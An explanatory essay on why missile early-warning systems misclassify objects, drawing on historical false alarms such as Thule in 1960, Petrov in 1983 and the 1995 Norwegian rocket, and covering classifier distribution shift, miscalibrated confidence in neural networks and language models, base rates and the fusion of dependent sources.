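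The American satellites of that generation applied two further filters. They scanned the Earth every ten seconds in squares about a kilometre across, removed the smooth part of the background, and reported any square still brighter than a set threshold. Software then compared each bright square with the same square ten seconds earlier and later. A missile usually moves into another square within ten seconds, while most natural signals hardly move.

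A radar measures how long a pulse takes to return. If c is the speed of light, an echo that arrives after time t comes from a distance

R = ct/2.

The shift in a radar echo's frequency shows how fast an object is moving towards or away from the radar. The echo's strength depends on the object's size, shape, material and viewing angle, so it reveals little about any one of them. Radars that search thousands of kilometres of sky often lack the resolution to show an object's shape, so their software must classify the object by its speed, height and path.

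Misclassifications have four main sources, and one incident can involve several of them:

- A natural signal that the designers did not anticipate resembles a threat.
- Someone has set up the sensor or its software wrongly for the place or the task.
- The list of classes has no place for the true object, so the classifier picks the nearest class it has.
- A learned model meets data unlike the data it was trained on, which is called distribution shift.

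### The moon over Greenland

BMEWS, the American radar network built to warn of missile attack, opened its first station at Thule in Greenland on 1 October 1960. Four days later the station reported the moon as a potential missile threat.

The radar's power was part of the problem, because its pulses were strong enough to reach the moon and return. A radar that sends regular pulses can also badly misjudge the distance of such an echo. Suppose it sends 30 pulses a second. Each pulse then has time to travel 5,000 kilometres out and back before the next one leaves. An echo from farther away arrives after later pulses have left, and a simple receiver will match it to the most recent one. The moon is about 384,000 kilometres away, so its echo takes about 2.6 seconds, and the radar sends 76 more pulses in the meantime. The receiver would place the moon at

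384,000 − 76 × 5,000 = 4,000 km,

which is a believable distance for a missile over the Arctic. The pulse rate here is illustrative, but any radar that matches echoes to pulses in this way can make the same mistake.

The moon set off the Thule alarm. According to Ray, in *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, the Air Force required the builders to reject false alarms caused by meteors and atmospheric phenomena. Apparently no one thought to include the moon. The plans also included a tracking radar to follow individual objects and reduce false alarms, but Thule opened without it, and builders did not finish it until July 1961.

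The computers had predicted no impact points, which exposed the error, because a real missile's path ends somewhere on the ground. NORAD and SAC both treated the alarm as false, according to Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues in *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a study for the Defense Department. McManus (1996), in *BMEWS*, a memoir of his time as a radar technician at Thule, adds that the angles and speeds did not fit a real threat either, but that the number of echoes overwhelmed the computers. Engineers later made the receivers change frequency every second and a half whenever the moon was due to rise, so that they ignored its late echoes.

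The official study by Wainstein and colleagues, in which the alarm was a brief nuisance, is a safer guide than the more dramatic popular accounts. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, repeats a claim that the system reported an attack with 99.9% certainty, though he notes that accounts of what followed differ. The official study does not give this figure. McManus describes the doors of Cheyenne Mountain, NORAD's bunker in Colorado, staying locked for hours, but in 1960 NORAD was still using an interim centre and did not expect its hardened one before 1963.

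### Sunlight over Montana

The Soviet Union's Oko satellites had another safeguard against reflected sunlight. They viewed the American missile fields at a very shallow angle, past the edge of the Earth, so a rising missile would soon appear against black space. Sunlight reflected from the ground or low cloud had to travel a long way through the air, which absorbed some of it.

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the system reported a missile launch from the United States, and within minutes it had reported five. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge at the satellite command centre south of Moscow, told his superiors that the alarm was false.

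Forden and colleagues reconstructed the geometry. The satellite's shallow view normally suppressed sunlight, but at the moment of the alarm, a line from the satellite through Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana pointed straight at the sun. If there were high clouds over Montana, they could have sent a concentrated reflection towards the satellite instead of scattering the light in all directions, and at that height there was less air to absorb it. As different clouds caught the light, the system would have counted more launches. The role of the clouds is an informed guess, but it agrees with the findings of a Soviet commission, which reportedly concluded that the software had mishandled the signal in difficult lighting.

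Like the Thule alarm, this one came from an unanticipated natural signal. The crew checked the equipment and software and found no malfunction, according to *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025). A self-check detects parts that have stopped working as designed, and none had. The image from the satellite's sensor was more useful, because operators could view it separately from the computer's classification and could see no launch in it.

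Petrov had other reasons for doubt. A surprise attack seemed unlikely to him even in a tense year, and he did not think the United States would start a nuclear war with only a few missiles. The system was new, and false alarms were a known problem. Ground radar had not confirmed a launch, but it could detect missiles only well after launch, so in the first minutes it would have shown nothing even in a real attack. Petrov said in the Los Angeles Times' *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015) that he was not at all certain he was right.

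His judgement about numbers relied on an argument about American strategy, and it would have failed against a larger false alarm. If the sun had lit up a hundred clouds, only the picture and the radar would have been evidence against an attack.

Podvig thinks the claim that Petrov prevented a nuclear war is somewhat exaggerated, because there were further barriers between the false alarm and a launch. The system did misclassify a reading, and the alarm had probably gone automatically all the way to the General Staff. False alarms arrived there fairly regularly, and Podvig has found no evidence that anyone on the staff considered acting on this one. At that stage, the leadership could at most have issued a preliminary command, which made a launch order possible but did not give one. Soviet procedure then called for waiting for confirmation, typically nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.

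The Soviet Union apparently responded in 1984 by dedicating a satellite over the Atlantic to watch the same missile fields from a different angle. Sunlight can't produce a mirror reflection toward both satellites at once, so the second view helps against glare even though both satellites rely on infrared.

### A research rocket on a missile's path

On 25 January 1995 a Russian early-warning radar near Olenegorsk, in the far north-west, correctly detected a rocket rising from the Norwegian island of Andøya. The rocket was a Black Brant XII, which Norwegian and American scientists had launched to study the northern lights. By all indications the warning system raised an alarm.

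Forden and colleagues compared the Black Brant's flight with that of a Trident, the American submarine-launched missile. The rocket dropped its first two stages too low for the radar to detect. Its third stage also burned out below the radar's horizon, but it coasted up into view and trailed the rocket much as a Trident's discarded first stage would. The fourth stage then climbed at about the same height and speed as a Trident powered by its second stage. The nose cone also came off at a similar height. The radar could not make out the rocket's shape, so every feature it could measure pointed to a Trident.

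The wrong identification fitted a threatening explanation, even though a single missile flying away from Russia would be an unusual start to a war. The rocket crossed the path that missiles from the main American fields would take to Moscow, and a nuclear explosion high on that path could have blinded Russian radars just before a larger attack.

The incident shows what happens when the class list does not include the true object. Smaller research rockets had flown from Andøya many times, but this one was significantly larger. If the software's nearest match was a Trident, better measurements of speed and height would not have helped, because the rocket flew like one. The radar crews needed information from outside the radar. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice probably never reached them, and Norway later changed its notification procedure.

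The Russians have never released an official account, so it is less certain what persuaded them that there was no attack. Forden and colleagues infer that satellites over the American missile fields showed no launches there. Those satellites could not rule out missiles from submarines, which may be why the Russians reportedly followed the rocket for about ten minutes before ending the alert. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase to confer with his commanders. Podvig doubts this because no disinterested source has confirmed it and there is some evidence that officials demonstrated the briefcase to him a day later.

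### Aircraft taken for missiles

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, and killed three crew members. Patriot is a ground-based system that tracks and classifies objects in the air and can fire interceptors at them. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defense secretary, reported that the system had classified one aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the other as a ballistic missile.

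These cases mainly show a system set up wrongly for its task. Patriot's software, displays and procedures suited a heavy missile attack, in which there is no time to consider each object. In Iraq the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights, more than 4,000 for each missile. The batteries, about 60 in all, could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare error was likely to occur. The crews ran the system largely on automatic, so there was little to stop a wrong classification.

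A second layer of identification, known as identification friend or foe (IFF), should have caught the errors. Military aircraft carry a transponder that replies to a coded radio signal. The board judged that IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the RAF's inquiry into the Tornado listed the aircraft's failure to broadcast among the causes, along with the way Patriot classified targets and the rules for firing. IFF cannot distinguish an enemy missile from a friendly jet with a broken transponder or the wrong code, because neither replies.

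Neither mistake was discovered before the battery fired. Other radars might have had a better view of the aircraft, but the board found that American air-defence systems could not reliably exchange and match their tracks.

In December 2024, the US cruiser Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea after mistaking it for an incoming missile. Both aviators ejected and survived.

Setting up a sensor can also involve something as simple as aligning it with north. On 8 January 2020, hours after Iran fired missiles at American forces in Iraq, an Iranian air-defence unit near Tehran shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, killing all 176 people on board. Iran's civil aviation investigators reported that the crew had not realigned the radar with north after the unit moved.

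A mobile radar measures an object's angle from its own front. To get a compass bearing, the software adds the direction in which the vehicle faces:

bearing = direction of vehicle + measured angle.

An error in the stored direction shifts every bearing by the same amount. The tracks remain smooth, and distances and speeds remain correct, so an operator cannot see the fault on the display. The investigators put the error at slightly more than 100 degrees. An airliner that had just taken off from Tehran's main airport appeared to be approaching from another direction, and an operator who expected an American attack took it for a cruise missile. He could not reach his commanders and fired without their permission. Canada, which lost many citizens and residents, criticised Iran's report for offering too little evidence, so the details rest largely on Iran's own account.

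Again, no one found the error in time. The unit could have found it by comparing a single track with civilian air traffic, because any other airliner on a known route would have appeared just as far out of place.

### When a learned model meets new conditions

All these systems relied mainly on rules that people had written. A learned classifier adds another problem because nobody chooses the features it relies on. It learns whatever features separate the classes in its training examples, and these may have nothing to do with the object.

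A model can misclassify readings when conditions differ from those in its training data. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this problem, called distribution shift, with a model that finds flooded buildings in overhead pictures. If its training pictures all come from Houston, it may do badly in Germany or Russia, where the land and the buildings look different. According to the paper, operators can sometimes see a model getting worse, but not always.

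An early military example became public in December 2021. Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence official, described an experimental target-recognition program. It had received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at a slanting angle. Testers then gave it data from a different sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly overhead. The program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", according to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The 90% in the headline refers to the program's confidence in its answers, not its measured accuracy. Simpson blamed the training data.

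His account is a spoken summary that omits the number of pictures and the type of model. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so nobody can tell from it which change caused the errors.

Newer work separates these influences. Missile-warning data are mostly secret, so the nearest public measurements come from radar pictures of vehicles on the ground. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, tested a modern image classifier on two public collections. The older, MSTAR, shows ten military vehicles, and the newer and harder, ATRNet-STAR, shows 40 civilian vehicle types in five kinds of surroundings. He trained and tested the classifier on whole pictures, on pictures with the vehicle blacked out, and on pictures with all but the vehicle and its immediate surroundings blacked out. He ran each test three times and reported averages.

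On MSTAR, the classifier was 99.1% accurate with whole pictures. It was still 73.3% accurate when the vehicle was blacked out and only a thin frame of ground was left, compared with 10% for guessing. The test pictures showed much the same ground as the training pictures, so the classifier could identify a vehicle from its surroundings.

Shaya then trained the classifier on ATRNet-STAR pictures of sandstone and bare soil and tested it on pictures of factories, city streets and woodland.

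| Part of the picture shown | Accuracy in the training surroundings | Accuracy in new surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |

Random guessing would give 2.5% accuracy. In new surroundings, accuracy rose by eight percentage points when Shaya hid the background, which shows that the classifier had been using the background and was being misled by it. But most of the drop remained, so the background explains only part of the failure. A developer who tested only in familiar surroundings would have measured 96.8% accuracy and had no reason to suspect a problem.

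Broader training on radar images did not solve the problem. Shaya repeated the tests with SARATR-X, a model first trained on about 180,000 radar images. It relied on the background more than the ordinary classifier did, and its accuracy in new surroundings was 16.8%. Official results for the same benchmark rank the two types of model in the opposite order, though both do badly, so their ranking depends on details of training.

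Viewing angle also had a large effect. An airborne radar views the ground from above at an angle, and the collection contains pictures taken at 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees. Shaya trained classifiers on every combination of one, two or three of these angles, always with 230 pictures of each vehicle type, and tested them on the remaining angles. Average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees from the test angle, 39% when it was 30 degrees away and 26% when it was 45 degrees away. Spreading the same number of pictures over more angles did not help.

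An object can be misclassified because its radar echo comes mostly from a few corners and flat surfaces that reflect strongly towards the receiver, and turning the object slightly can change which ones do. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of the field, notes this effect and adds that accuracy often falls when the angle, the sensor or the target's configuration changes.

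These figures show how far a high score can depend on conditions the test did not vary. A plume classifier trained mainly on test launches from a few sites could similarly learn the terrain, the season or the usual hour of launch. The figures are not error rates for missile warning, because identifying a parked car against a cluttered background is a different problem from identifying a rocket plume, and a warning centre can restrict a model to conditions in which it has been tested.

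### New missiles, simulations and decoys

Developers have no data from a nuclear attack to train a model on, and little from the newest missiles. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, points out that peacetime data also differ from data recorded in a crisis, when forces move and operate differently. A model trained on peacetime data would therefore face distribution shift (inputs unlike its training data) when a correct answer matters most.

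Another of Shaya's tests resembles the arrival of a new missile. He gave the classifier pictures of most vehicle types at the test angle but withheld them for a few. With the nearest angle for those few types 45 degrees away, accuracy on them was 9.0%, down from 22.4% when no vehicle type had pictures at the test angle. The classifier assigned most of their pictures to types it had been given at that angle.

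This error resembles the one over the Norwegian rocket, except that here the correct class was on the classifier's list. In training, the classifier had seen only other vehicles from that angle, so it chose one of them. Updating a warning aid with plentiful data on familiar missiles could likewise make it worse at recognising a rare one, even though its average score rises.

When developers lack real examples, they usually simulate them. A program calculates how a radar signal would bounce off a model of the object, and developers train the classifier on the resulting pictures. *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (2025) describes this as the only viable option, since thousands of labelled real pictures are seldom available. But simulated pictures leave out some of what a real sensor records, and classifiers trained on them do poorly on real measurements. The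 researchers combined two simulators that simplify the physics in different ways, hoping that together they would cover more of what real radars record. A simulator can still include only what its designers know about the missile, which may be little if the weapon is new and foreign.

An enemy can also create the misleading signal deliberately. Above the atmosphere there is almost no air resistance, so a light balloon and a heavy warhead released together follow the same path at the same speed. A radar that classifies by speed and height can't tell them apart. With learned models, an attacker can sometimes craft an input that looks harmless to a person but makes a neural network give a wrong answer with high confidence. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green knew of no full remedy and considered such models too immature for nuclear operations without human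 control.

### Where learned classifiers do better

Rule-based systems also often perform poorly in situations their designers did not foresee, as Horowitz and colleagues note, and the incidents at Thule in 1960 and over Montana in 1983 support this. A month of Thule's own radar echoes would have included repeated returns from the moon. A model trained on that data could have learned to dismiss those returns if someone had labelled them correctly.

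Learned models therefore have their best chance of correctly classifying harmless events, because examples are plentiful. Space Force crews examine thousands of potential missile events each month, according to C4ISRNET. The Soviet satellites sent nearly all their raw data to the ground, which Forden and colleagues saw as an advantage because it gave the Russians, over the years, a detailed record of sunlit clouds and other natural backgrounds. The American satellites of the time filtered their data on board and sent down only about half a percent, discarding much of what a model would now need.

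The best measured comparison between learned and fixed methods comes from outside missile warning. NET-VISA, a nuclear-test monitoring program that uses past data, missed about half as many events as the older software. Shaya's classifier scored 99.1% on familiar pictures, which shows how well a learned classifier can do when conditions stay the same, but he did not compare it with written rules.

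Northrop Grumman has tried to apply this strength directly to warning with software designed to reduce false missile tracks. The company trained it on real data to judge objects by features such as speed, shape and altitude. John Stengel, who directed the work, told C4ISRNET that more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks, so crews will need help sorting them. He also said that developers must add new foreign weapons to the training data as they appear. The company has not published figures for how many false tracks the software removes or how many real missiles it mislabels.

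The second figure matters because a filter that has learned to recognise false tracks can mistake an unfamiliar missile for one, which would mean a missed attack. Northrop's design guards against this by marking a doubtful track and leaving the decision to the operator. The missile stays on the screen, but a busy crew may dismiss it because it is labelled as probably false.

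## Why does a wrong alert arrive with high confidence?

Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a launch warning to be false in September 1983, recalled that the satellites had reported the missiles "with the highest degree of certainty" (quoted in Sankaran, 2019, *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*). Misplaced confidence can originate in the classifier, or it can arise later, when people overlook how rare real launches are or when software combines sources that are not independent.

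### How a classifier produces its score

A neural network (a program that learns its calculations from examples) first works out a raw score for each class on its list. It then converts the raw scores into shares that add up to 100%, usually with a formula known as softmax. If z₁ to zₙ are the raw scores, the share for class i is

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(zₙ)).

The confidence score is the largest share when the exponential of each raw score is divided by the sum of all the exponentials. If the raw scores are 4 for missile, 1 for aircraft and 0 for background, the exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3. "Missile" therefore gets 54.6 out of 58.3, or 94%.

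The formula only compares the classes with one another, so a reading that belongs to none of them still receives shares that add up to 100%. Raw scores of −6, −9 and −10 could mean that the reading fits every class badly, but they give the same 94% because the gaps between them are the same.

Confidence can even rise as a reading becomes less like the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved this for a very common type of network, whose units, called ReLUs, pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the possible inputs into regions and applies one linear formula in each. An input that moves further and further in one direction eventually stays in a single region, and from there the gaps between raw scores almost always grow in proportion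 to the distance. In the example, doubling the distance might turn scores of 4, 1 and 0 into 8, 2 and 0, which raises the confidence in "missile" to 99.7%. Tripling it would raise the confidence to 99.99%.

Real sensors have a maximum reading, and *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out that confidence cannot become arbitrarily high when inputs are bounded, though it can still be high. There are also partial remedies. Hein and his co-authors trained networks to give low confidence on inputs far from the training data, with little loss of accuracy on the original task. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class that dominates the others as an input moves away from the training data.

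These remedies work only if an unfamiliar object produces measurements unlike those in the training data. The Norwegian research rocket of 1995 flew much like a Trident missile, so an extra class for unusual measurements would not have caught it.

### What a score of 90% should mean

A confidence score is useful if it is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the answers are right. For example, predictions made with 80% confidence should be correct about 80% of the time (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, *Beyond Overconfidence*, 2025).

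Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 tracks. It gives 800 of them a score of 95%, and 760 of those labels are right, which is exactly 95%. It gives the other 200 a score of 70%, but only 100 of those labels are right, or 50%. A common summary, the expected calibration error, averages the gaps by the size of each group:

(800/1,000) × 0 + (200/1,000) × 0.20 = 0.04.

A confidence score can be off by only four percentage points on average and still be 20 points too high for one group of tracks. If those are the unusual tracks, the score is unreliable when the crew most needs it.

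Developers can often correct a model's confidence after training. The simplest method, temperature scaling, divides every raw score by the same number before applying softmax. Dividing raw scores of 4, 1 and 0 by two lowers the confidence in the top class from 94% to 74%. The order of the classes stays the same, so a wrong label remains wrong but has lower confidence. Developers choose the divisor using examples with known answers, so the correction is tuned to the conditions in which they collected those examples.

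Hekler and his co-authors tested how well image classifiers' confidence matches their accuracy when conditions change. Older classifiers tended to be overconfident, but three newer ones were underconfident on familiar pictures. One of the newer models, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time with a calibration error of 9.4 points, which a correction called temperature scaling reduced to 1.6. They then distorted the pictures with noise, blur, fog and other effects at five levels of severity. For EVA, another of the newer models, temperature scaling increased the calibration error by 1.8 points at the fourth level and 3.4 at the fifth, compared with no correction.

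Without correction, the newer models became better calibrated as the distortion increased, because their accuracy fell towards their confidence scores, which had been too low. But when the team retrained the models on a much smaller collection of skin photographs, calibration error again rose as accuracy fell. Warning data are more like the skin photographs, because examples of some missiles are scarce. *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) also found that calibration error grew steadily with distortion for every method it tested on a standard set of small pictures.

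Tests on artificially distorted data may be a poor guide to how models handle real changes, such as a new sensor. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks with real changes in the scanner, place or population. Methods that improved calibration in the new conditions often worsened it in the familiar ones. If warning data behave the same way, developers may have to choose between confidence scores that are well calibrated for routine harmless events and scores that stay well calibrated in a crisis. Averaging the answers of several models improved calibration in both conditions, so it could reduce this trade-off.

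### The stated confidence of language models

A language model can also write a confidence figure when asked. It generates this figure as part of its text, and the figure may not match any probability inside the model.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, put 200 private multiple-choice questions to 15 models, most of which now have successors. They used the Brier score, the average of

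(stated probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Being 90% sure costs 0.01 if the answer is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Someone who guesses among four options and honestly states 25% scores 0.1875 on average. Five of the 15 models did worse than that, although the best two scored 0.103, about level with the one human tester's 0.105.

More recent models still show the problem. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, a study from the company Toryx, Sánchez (2026) gave models a quiz on reading charts. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro both had an average stated confidence of about 98%. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 97% of the time and Gemini 84%, so a reader could not have told from the stated confidence which model to trust. In a separate test, Sánchez asked models questions about financial documents, first with only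 the relevant files and then with those files mixed in among others. Gemini's accuracy fell from 85% to 68%, and the other five models also lost accuracy. This task is close to an intelligence analyst's search through mixed files, though some of the study's conclusions depend on how strictly the answers are graded.

Researchers disagree about whether a model's stated confidence even helps to separate better answers from worse ones. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) found that on a narrow task, the stated confidence of five of six models either didn't help to identify right answers or tended to be higher for wrong ones. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open mathematical conjectures that it rated itself at least 50% likely to solve. It was highly overconfident,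 but more often than not it had given higher probabilities to the problems it went on to solve.

Training may explain part of a model's high confidence in a wrong alert. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* cites work by Xie and colleagues in which models that learned by imitating examples tended towards calibrated confidence, while training for rewards made them overconfident. An officer can learn little from a stated confidence of 98% without a record of how often that model's 98% answers were right on the same kind of task.

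### When nearly every track is false

Even a well-calibrated classifier becomes overconfident if the base rate, meaning the share of examined events that are real launches, is much lower in service than in its test data.

The best public figure comes from the US Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), the satellites that watch for missile plumes. Sodders (2023), in *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*, an article for Space Systems Command, reported more than 6,500 potential missile events a month and some 1,200 false alarms for every real event. A flagged track chosen at random is therefore real with probability

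1 / (1 + 1,200) ≈ 0.08%.

To bring in other evidence, it is easier to use odds. The odds that a track is real start at 1 to 1,200. Each new piece of evidence multiplies them by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the threat is real than if it is not:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

Suppose developers test a classifier on equal numbers of real and false tracks, and 99% of the tracks it scores at 99% are real. The odds in that test started at 1 to 1, so a 99% score has a likelihood ratio of 99. In service, where false tracks outnumber real ones by 1,200 to 1, the same score gives odds of 99 to 1,200, or a probability of 7.6%. The missiles and the sensor are unchanged, but the displayed 99% is now about thirteen times the true probability. Developers can correct for this if they know the base rate, though the base rate changes in a crisis.

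The 1,200 to 1 ratio is uncertain. With 6,500 events a month, it implies that only about five are real. Aviation Week's *Spacecom* reported that the US military had tracked more than 11,000 missile launches in the war in Ukraine, which must mean hundreds a month. Futurism's *Tracking Missiles* quotes a Lockheed Martin executive as saying that there are more than 1,000 ballistic missile launches worldwide each year. Sodders must be counting a narrower kind of event, or averaging over a quieter period, but does not define "event". If real launches are more common than the ratio implies, a flagged track is more likely to be real than the calculation suggests.

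### Northrop Grumman's false-track software

The same article gives the budget for Northrop Grumman's false-track software as $5.4 million. In a proof-of-concept study with more than 100,000 tracks, the software cut false tracks by 80% without discarding any real event. The company's web page, *Ground Systems*, gives the reduction as 70%.

| Cut in false tracks | False tracks per real launch | Chance that a flagged track is real |
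|---|---|---|
| None | 1,200 | 0.08% |
| 70% | 360 | 0.28% |
| 80% | 240 | 0.41% |
| 99% | 12 | 7.7% |

The crew would have to consider about 43 events a day instead of more than 200, but any one remaining track would still almost certainly be false. An 80% cut only moves the odds that a track is real from 1 in 1,200 to 1 in 240, which is a likelihood ratio of 5.

Most real launches are tests, space launches or missiles fired in other countries' wars, not attacks on the United States. If one real launch in 10,000 were part of an attack on the United States, a track that survived the filter would have about a one in 2.4 million chance of being part of one. Crews also have evidence such as the launch site, the heading and the number of missiles, which can raise the odds enormously. A hundred tracks from Russian missile fields would be far more likely to be an attack on the United States than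 one track in the Middle East.

The result on real events is encouraging but may rest on too few real tracks to be conclusive. If the study's tracks had the same mix as those in service, only about 83 of the 100,000 were real. Software that missed 3.6% of real launches would still have a one in twenty chance of missing none of 83. At five real events a month, that rate would mean about two missed launches a year. The study may have included more real tracks, which would lower the upper limit on the miss rate, but Sodders gives no count.

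Accounts also differ on whether operators would see doubtful tracks. Sodders wrote that the software would show operators fewer false events, but Northrop's John Stengel told C4ISRNET that they would still see doubtful tracks. Hiding those tracks would save the crew more time but could conceal a real missile.

It is unclear whether the software entered service. Sodders expected the Space Force to accept it by early 2025, and Reim, in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%*, reported that operational use would start that year. Northrop still calls it a "concept" on an undated web page. In September 2025 the Space Force accepted a major delivery of FORGE, its new software for processing infrared data. Neither Space Operations Command, whose squadron uses FORGE, nor Space Systems Command mentioned the false-track filter when announcing the delivery. There are no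 public figures on missed launches for either system.

FORGE contains machine learning, although the official announcements didn't mention it. Its developer, SciTec (2025), describes AI and machine learning "throughout the stack" and says the new processing makes the system much more sensitive, so it can detect stealthier threats. Greater sensitivity usually produces more false tracks, as Stengel said of better sensors, so FORGE could add to the problem that Northrop's filter is meant to reduce. SciTec gives no false-alarm figures.

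### One source counted twice

Confirmation by a second source should raise confidence, but only to the extent that the source could have disagreed. Start again from odds of 1 to 1,200, and suppose two independent sources each report a launch with a likelihood ratio of 100. The odds become

(1/1,200) × 100 × 100 ≈ 8.3,

which is a probability of 89%. If the second source merely repeats the first, its report would have been the same whether or not the launch was real. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the odds are

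(1/1,200) × 100 × 1 ≈ 0.083,

or 7.7%. Software that treats the two reports as independent will display 89% when the right answer is 7.7%.

Partial dependence between sources causes much of the same overconfidence. Suppose that two sources each report every real launch and falsely report a launch in one of every 100 harmless events, and that when the first source is wrong, the second sometimes repeats the error and otherwise reports independently.

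| How often the second source copies a false report | Correct probability that the launch is real |
|---|---|
| Never | 89% |
| 10% of the time | 43% |
| 50% of the time | 14% |
| Always | 7.7% |

A one in ten chance that one source is copying another is enough to make a strong warning more likely false than true. This is the quantitative case for dual phenomenology, the practice of confirming a warning with sensors that detect different physical effects. An infrared satellite and a radar, for example, have few errors in common.

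Two reports that agree may come from the same source, and this can be hard to see. In June 1980, faulty equipment at NORAD sent false reports of missiles to the command posts at both SAC and the Pentagon. An officer who counted these as two confirmations would have been wrong, because both came from the same circuit. In written intelligence, a second agency may repeat a report in its own words without saying where it came from. A language model that retrieves both versions will probably present the claim as better supported because the two passages agree. Two classifiers can also share errors if they use the same satellite picture or learned from the same training data.

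### Two sources that disagree

Fusion software can also report certainty when its sources disagree. The best-known example concerns Dempster's rule, a method for combining evidence that Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s. Engineers have long used it in sensor fusion, though it is not publicly known whether any missile-warning centre does. The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh published an objection to the rule in 1979.

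Zadeh's example concerned a medical diagnosis, but it fits a warning centre well. Let A be a sunlit cloud, B a missile and C a satellite. One sensor's software gives A 99% and B 1%. The other's gives C 99% and B 1%. The rule multiplies the shares that the two sources give to each pair of explanations, discards the pairs that contradict each other, and rescales what is left to 100%. Only one pair agrees:

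B and B: 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001.

The rule discards the other 99.99% as conflict and rescales the remainder, which raises B to 100%. The combined result is that a missile is certain, even though both sensors had indicated that one was very unlikely.

Defenders of the rule reply that the answer follows from the inputs. The first source gave C no chance and the second gave A no chance, so if both sources are completely reliable, only B remains. Ordinary probability theory gives the same result if you start with the three explanations equally likely and multiply the same numbers, so the objection isn't specific to Dempster's rule.

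They add that nobody should treat a real sensor as completely reliable. Shafer's method lets the user first discount each source by setting aside part of its weight as "don't know". With just 1% set aside for each source, the rule gives A and C 49% each and B about 1.5%. Rolf Haenni similarly argued in 2005 that the fault lay in the model of the sources rather than in the rule. Philippe Smets preferred to leave out the rescaling, so that the 99.99% conflict remains visible and may indicate that the true explanation is missing from the list.

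These replies defend the mathematics, but engineers still have a practical problem. Classifiers rarely output exactly zero, but an overconfident one can come close. If each source gives the other's preferred explanation a one-in-a-million chance, multiplying the shares still gives B 98%. The discount has to reflect how often each sensor is badly wrong, which may be unknown for rare conditions. A fusion program that reports only the final percentage also omits the most useful fact in the example, that the sensors disagree almost completely.

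### Does machine learning make early warning safer?

Scholars disagree about how AI and autonomous systems affect the risk of accidental war. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) lists Chyba, Johnson and Futter among those who think such systems are destabilising, for example because machines may escalate a conflict before people can step in. It also cites Cox and Williams, and Horowitz in earlier work with Scharre and Velez-Green, who argue that these systems can also be stabilising because better warning could give leaders more time. The worry about speed applies mainly to systems that act, while for an aid that only advises, the main question is how people respond to the false alarms that remain.

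Fewer false alarms are a real gain, but people may believe the remaining alarms more readily, because the software has already removed the obviously false ones. A simple way to compare the two effects is

false alarms believed = number of false alarms × share that people believe.

If the software removes 80% of false alarms and people become twice as likely to believe each of the rest, the number of false alarms they believe still falls by 60%. They would have to become five times as likely to believe each one to cancel the gain. That could happen if people believed alerts in strict proportion to the chance that a flagged track is real, since that chance also rises fivefold, from 0.08% to 0.4%. But crews probably don't work this way. They look for a pattern strong enough to report, and 0.4% is far below any sensible threshold. The gain is more doubtful if crews treat the software's approval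 as confirmation, because they would then be counting the same satellite data twice.

The calculation also assumes, probably wrongly, that the software removes dangerous false alarms as readily as trivial ones. A filter that learns from routine data will mostly remove the easy cases, and the false alarms that remain will look more like missiles. The alarms of 1979 and 1980 would have bypassed a filter on satellite tracks, because the false data entered NORAD's computers or its outgoing messages. An 80% cut in false tracks could leave the risk from the worst alarms almost unchanged.

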